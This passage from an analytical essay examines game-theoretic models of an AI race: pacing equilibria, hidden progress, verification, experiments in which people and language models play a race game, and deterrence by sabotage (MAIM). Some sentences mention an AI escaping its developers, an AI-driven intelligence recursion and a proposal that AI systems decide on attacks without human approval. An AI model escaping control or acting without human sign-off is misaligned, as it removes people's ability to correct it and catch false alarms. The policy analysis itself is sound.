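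Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the game is a deadlock. Between the cutoffs, both would rather pace together, but a firm that expects its rival to always race will race too. If each firm had to choose one speed and keep to it, this range would be a prisoner's dilemma. That follows from the model's payoffs when the hazard is constant, though Fudenberg and Koh do not put it this way. Pacing is stable in this range because a firm that speeds up cannot gain much of a lead before its rival notices and responds. Above the upper cutoff, even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing to the safe pace for a while.

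Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on everything the firms have done so far. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, firms that start level race permanently in every equilibrium. The exact condition is that the discount rate plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example.

They also derive a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. It applies when the firms start level with safety, *g* is above 0.5 and the discount rate is above α. A firm can always guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's fear of disaster, so no equilibrium can be dangerous enough to leave it with less.

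If capability is already far above safety at the start, firms lose so much by waiting that even those following the pacing strategy keep racing. In the model, a disaster costs firms only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society, and a government has more reason to do that than a company.

### Hidden progress

The result changes if rivals see each other's progress late. Suppose a new model becomes visible, and starts to produce profits and danger, only after a lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag's length, and keeps that lead even if its rival then races too.

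Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. At low risk it was impossible even without a lag, and at high risk it remains an equilibrium however long the lag is. With the discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.6 used above, their formula gives a maximum lag of 0.09, in arbitrary units of time. At a hazard of 0.9 the maximum is 0.61, so firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, monitor their internal models.

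Governments would find that harder to accept. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about how much rivals could learn about each other and what would follow. Miles Brundage wants to base verification on computing power, because few companies make advanced chips. But a country can rent a data centre abroad, and outsiders cannot easily tell what the chips are being used for. Brundage suggests combining inspections with secure hardware that confirms how chips are used, so that little computing power is unaccounted for.

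Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. They argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. That might help with weapons, but it would not reveal whether a civilian laboratory was racing to AGI.

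Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks secrecy makes the period before AGI the most dangerous, because governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may assume the worst. Faster development could make the world more stable by shortening that period, provided rivals could follow the progress through published test results and the use of computing power. AGI might then help governments predict how others would react in a crisis.

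Kreps's proposal combines speed with openness, but the models support only the openness. In the RAND model, a higher chance that AGI arrives soon makes retaliation a weaker threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater speed puts capability further ahead of safety. Kreps describes openness as a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage, and she suggests opening up in small, verifiable steps. Brundage sees competition pushing the other way. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if rivals did. Outside testing of new models took days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

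Evidence that a rival is holding back makes restraint safer, but evidence about who is ahead may not, and inspectors would probably find both. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, and they expect uncertainty about the lead to favour a pause.

Secrecy can also make defeat look worse than it would be. James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, so a nuclear-armed country that came second would still be dangerous to invade. If he is right, the winner's advantage is smaller than advocates of racing assume. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival's AGI to disarm it has as much reason to race as it would if the threat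 were real.

### Experiments with people and language models

The models assume that players choose whatever serves them best. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran a company competing with one other. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but risked losing everything they had earned. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

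Within a single round, the game is a deadlock. A player who chooses Unsafe gets 2.4 if the rival chooses Safe and 2 if the rival chooses Unsafe, while a player who chooses Safe gets 1 or 0.6 respectively. The prize and the risk change that over the whole race. Under the game's rules, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

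The data supported neither of the main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often at 60% as at 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. They did choose Unsafe less often at both of those levels than at 10%, a condition the researchers added later. (A caption in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

The clearest pattern, from an exploratory analysis, was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

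In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, while people's choices covered all eleven that the researchers identified.

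A simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population predicted 99% Unsafe play at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. An eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed no such shift. It never chose Unsafe in one version of the story but did so up to about a third of the time in others, although the rules were identical. Qwen recalled the rules correctly in 97% of tests but worked out the next state of the race in only 22%. Pham and colleagues did not report the same checks for the other seven models, so those models' choices may not reflect an understanding of the game either.

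Neither experiment can show whether the United States and China are in a stag hunt. A setback in the game hurts only the player who suffers it, whereas the case for a stag hunt depends on a disaster that would hurt both countries. Governments also have advisers, intelligence services and far more to lose than online participants do. The results from human players are more relevant to how a race might escalate. If governments respond to each other as those players did, a government that saw its rival cut corners would be more likely to do the same, even if neither had wanted to take the risk at the start.

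## Deterrence by sabotage: mutual assured AI malfunction

In the models so far, a country whose rival races can either race too or hold back. It could also try to stop the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments will do this, and that the prospect of it could keep all of them from racing to superintelligence. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

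### The argument for MAIM

Suppose a government learns that its rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, people everywhere could die. If the rival keeps control, it could develop weapons that defeat any other country, perhaps even one with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that either outcome threatens the government's survival, so it will disable the project before it is finished. A rival that foresees this has much less reason to start.

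A government has reason to fear a rival's AI project even if it dismisses one of the two dangers. It still has to fear an accident if it trusts the rival's intentions, and domination if it thinks AI is easy to control.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call it the most plausible way to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and also a plausible way to lose control. Sabotage could start with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

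Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), separates two claims in the proposal. The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default, because the largest AI projects need huge data centres that rivals can find and damage. The prescriptive claim is that governments should preserve this vulnerability and make the standoff safer by telling each other what they would attack, agreeing on a ladder of responses, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until governments can move to something easier to verify.

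Either claim could be true without the other. If sabotage is likely but would start a war, the description is right but the advice is dangerous. There is little public evidence for the description. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives his own views, David Abecassis asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (early 2026), Mazarr found that neither government seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. This is also what we would expect to see if MAIM were real but no project had yet looked like a bid for dominance.

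### What it takes to deter a bid

MAIM is a game in which the players take turns. One country decides whether to make a bid for superintelligence. The other watches, then decides whether to sabotage it. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from Hendrycks and colleagues, suppose a bid gains 10 if it succeeds and costs 5 if sabotage stops it, while holding back is worth 0. If sabotage stops the bid with probability *s*, the bid has an expected value of

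10(1 − *s*) − 5*s*

This is negative only when *s* is above 2/3. To stop a bid, the rival has to notice it, decide to act and then succeed. If each step has an 85% chance, sabotage stops the bid only 61% of the time, which is too little. Raising each chance to 90% brings this to 73%, which is enough.

To be deterred, a country needs to be assured that it will be safe if it holds back, as well as threatened with sabotage if it makes a bid. If it still faces a 20% chance of sabotage when it holds back, with the same loss of 5, then holding back is worth −1, and *s* has to exceed 11/15, or about 73.3%. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time now fall just short, at 72.9%. If the rival cannot tell a bid from restraint, sabotage is equally likely either way, and no amount of it makes restraint the better choice.

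The rival, in turn, gains from sabotage only if it prevents more expected loss than retaliation would cause. Suppose the rival would lose 20 units if a bid succeeded, and sabotage would cut the bid's chance of success by 70 percentage points. Sabotage then prevents an expected loss of 14 units, so the rival should act only if it expects to lose less than 14 from retaliation. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that a bid is under way, the limit falls to 7.

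### How much a bid could win

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. They point out that China was only months behind the United States, that it could probably steal the leading models, and that nuclear powers could protect their weapons against AI-enabled attacks. James Fearon's argument that countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after AGI supports their view.

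Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, and that governments cannot base their security on hoping it won't. The objection also doesn't affect their argument from loss of control, because an AI that escaped its developers would threaten other countries even if the developers could never have dominated them.

A smaller prize would make the first country easier to deter, but it would also give its rival less reason to risk retaliation. A very large prize would have the opposite effects. If success is worth 100 instead of 10, sabotage has to stop the bid more than 95% of the time to deter the first country. Abecassis similarly argues that a mere delay may not deter a government that thinks permanent security or permanent subjugation is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would press on against a determined response,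 whatever the consequences. They may be right about most governments, but deterrence has to work on the ones most tempted to bid.

### Seeing a bid and knowing what counts as one

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis argues that a recursion might go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge a model's capabilities from a distance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that AI companies have lax security and data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily.

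Delaney notes that if AI progress is very fast, China may miss an American bid, and if it is slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. MAIM works best in between, when a bid takes months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying could provide that information at first, but only while AI companies remain easy to spy on.

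Countries must also decide what to forbid. Abecassis worries about "salami slicing", in which a country approaches full automation of AI research in steps too small to justify an attack, as do Wildeford and Delaney. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without people would clearly cross the line, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, they say, no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

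That example offers limited reassurance because countries can easily stay far from a destructive cyberattack, whereas every company that improves its AI moves closer to a recursion through its ordinary work. A vague line therefore exposes restrained countries to sabotage too, which raises the threshold in the example above. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks to make the line clearer. If talks fail, they say, early and limited sabotage can itself show that a country has crossed it.

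### Whether sabotage would work

In an early critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis thinks that less drastic sabotage would only slow a project down, because developers can return to saved versions of a model and could probably stop an attack on their hardware before it reached most of the machines. He notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached.

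Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced chips come from fragile supply chains, and that protecting an AI project against every kind of attack would take so much time and effort that it would slow the project too. Whether a delay is enough to deter a country depends on what happens afterwards. In the example, suppose the first country loses 5 from sabotage but keeps an even chance of succeeding later, which is still worth 10. The loss and the expected gain then cancel out, so holding back would not be the better choice even if an attack were certain.

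Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well make a bid. In the example, if being sabotaged is only 1 worse than restraint, instead of 5, sabotage has to succeed 91% of the time to deter a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can still steer a determined country away from the riskiest methods. This is a good answer if restraint means giving up only recursion, because a country that holds back then keeps a valuable AI programme that a bid would put at risk, but a poor one if restraint means giving up advanced AI altogether.

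### Whether anyone would dare

Sabotage may also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States could make that choice more likely by threatening massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress.

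Hendrycks and Khoja think a ladder of escalating responses makes the threat more believable, since intelligence agencies already spy and prepare cyberattacks, and each step shows that a government is willing to take the next. But the higher steps, which are more likely to stop a project, are less believable. Mazarr argues that a country that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks might be able to block the attack, which gives the rival a reason to strike early on doubtful evidence. He and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that false alarms could start a war, but argue that the race to superintelligence would create the same fears without MAIM. This defense works only if MAIM's ladders and inspections prevent more false alarms than its threats cause, and nobody has evidence on this yet.

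Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but the first two imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage. In the example, that would deter a bid only if the first country lost about 14 from sabotage instead of 5, even if sabotage always stopped the project. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from fear of the war that might follow. Abecassis calls this deterrence by punishment and considers it more dangerous than deterrence by denial, in which an attempt would fail.

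### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and weapons that survive a first strike. They find that MAIM lacks, or may lack, most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison with nuclear deterrence was only a teaching aid. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disabling a project before it is finished, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur does not have to survive a first strike, and sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it.

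Anonymity protects the saboteur from retaliation, but it also makes the warning that early sabotage is supposed to send less clear, because a country can hardly learn what its rival will not tolerate if it does not know which rival attacked.

Mazarr's criticism is harder to answer, and the distinction between revenge and prevention makes it stronger. In his view, nuclear peace held because both sides knew that a first strike could not save them from retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that work. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and disperse and protect their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the AI industry more resilient.

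This contradicts the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to avoid drastic protection against sabotage. The disagreement is about how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. If a recursion could bring dominance within months, well-protected data centres would shield a country that attempted one from sabotage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, in which case no single moment would justify a strike, and leaving data centres exposed would only make a strike more likely.

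### When both sides sabotage

A threat of sabotage succeeds when nobody has to carry it out, but in Root's RAND models the countries do sabotage each other. His first model is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. This resembles the case above in which restraint offers no protection.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI. Each makes the competition less stable. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play could sustain restraint through the threat of future racing. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last model, which adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not follow its developers' intentions. These dangers could give them a shared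 interest in limiting who can build AGI.

Abecassis describes tabletop exercises, where people play the governments in a crisis, that produced something like Root's first result. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not seen sabotage halt AI development in any of these exercises, though he acknowledges the sample is small.

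### Sabotage as a way to enforce an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses the threat of destruction to support an agreement. In this scenario, which is a recommendation and not a forecast, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Because the deal has to work without trust, the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips and put them in data centres that both can audit, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains.

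Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) describes how the deal would be enforced. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within American reach. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending permission. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy its data centres.

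This deal answers several objections to MAIM. It defines a violation, its audits help detect one, and the location of the data centres makes them easy to destroy. But computing power keeps growing under the deal, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Using the AI Futures Project's own estimates, Forethought calculates that if the deal broke down in 2040, AI could improve itself about 600 times as fast as it would without the extra computing power. A year-long process might then take less than a day, so even a short delay in detecting a violation could be fatal.

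Forethought doubts even more that a government would carry out the threat. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. Both countries would have some chips stored out of the other's reach, but China would have far fewer, so its computing power would fall from about half the American level to a tenth of it. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which would mean destroying most of the other's physical economy. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could decide whether to attack without human approval. This would avoid the problem of a government hesitating, but no human could then catch a false alarm before the attack.

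The AI Futures Project does not expect its plan to be easy. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's authors individually put the chance of such a deal at 3% to 15%, and their analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

### Which game MAIM resembles

MAIM is best understood as a sequential deterrence game, and it works as intended only if two conditions hold. A country that sees its rival bid for AI dominance must prefer risking war to letting the bid succeed, and the rival must prefer giving up the bid to risking war. In their reconstruction of the argument, Wildeford and Delaney attribute the first preference to China and the second to the United States.

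If both countries would rather give way than fight, the confrontation after a bid is a game of chicken. Each then gains by convincing the other that it will not back down, and threatening massive retaliation may work as well as threatening sabotage. If neither would give way, the threats will not prevent a war.

The prospect of sabotage can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt before either country bids for dominance. Suppose the payoffs are those from the first section, T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and that whenever at least one country races, there is an 80% chance that sabotage stops the race and leaves both with a payoff of 1. T then falls to 1.6, P falls to 1.2 and S rises to 0.8. R is still 3, so mutual restraint is now the best outcome for both countries, and the trust threshold is 22%. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold is 67%, and if it works less than a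 third of the time, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. This assumes that sabotage spares countries that hold back. If it also hit them 80% of the time, R would fall to 1.4, below T, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma, with lower payoffs than the original for every outcome except S.
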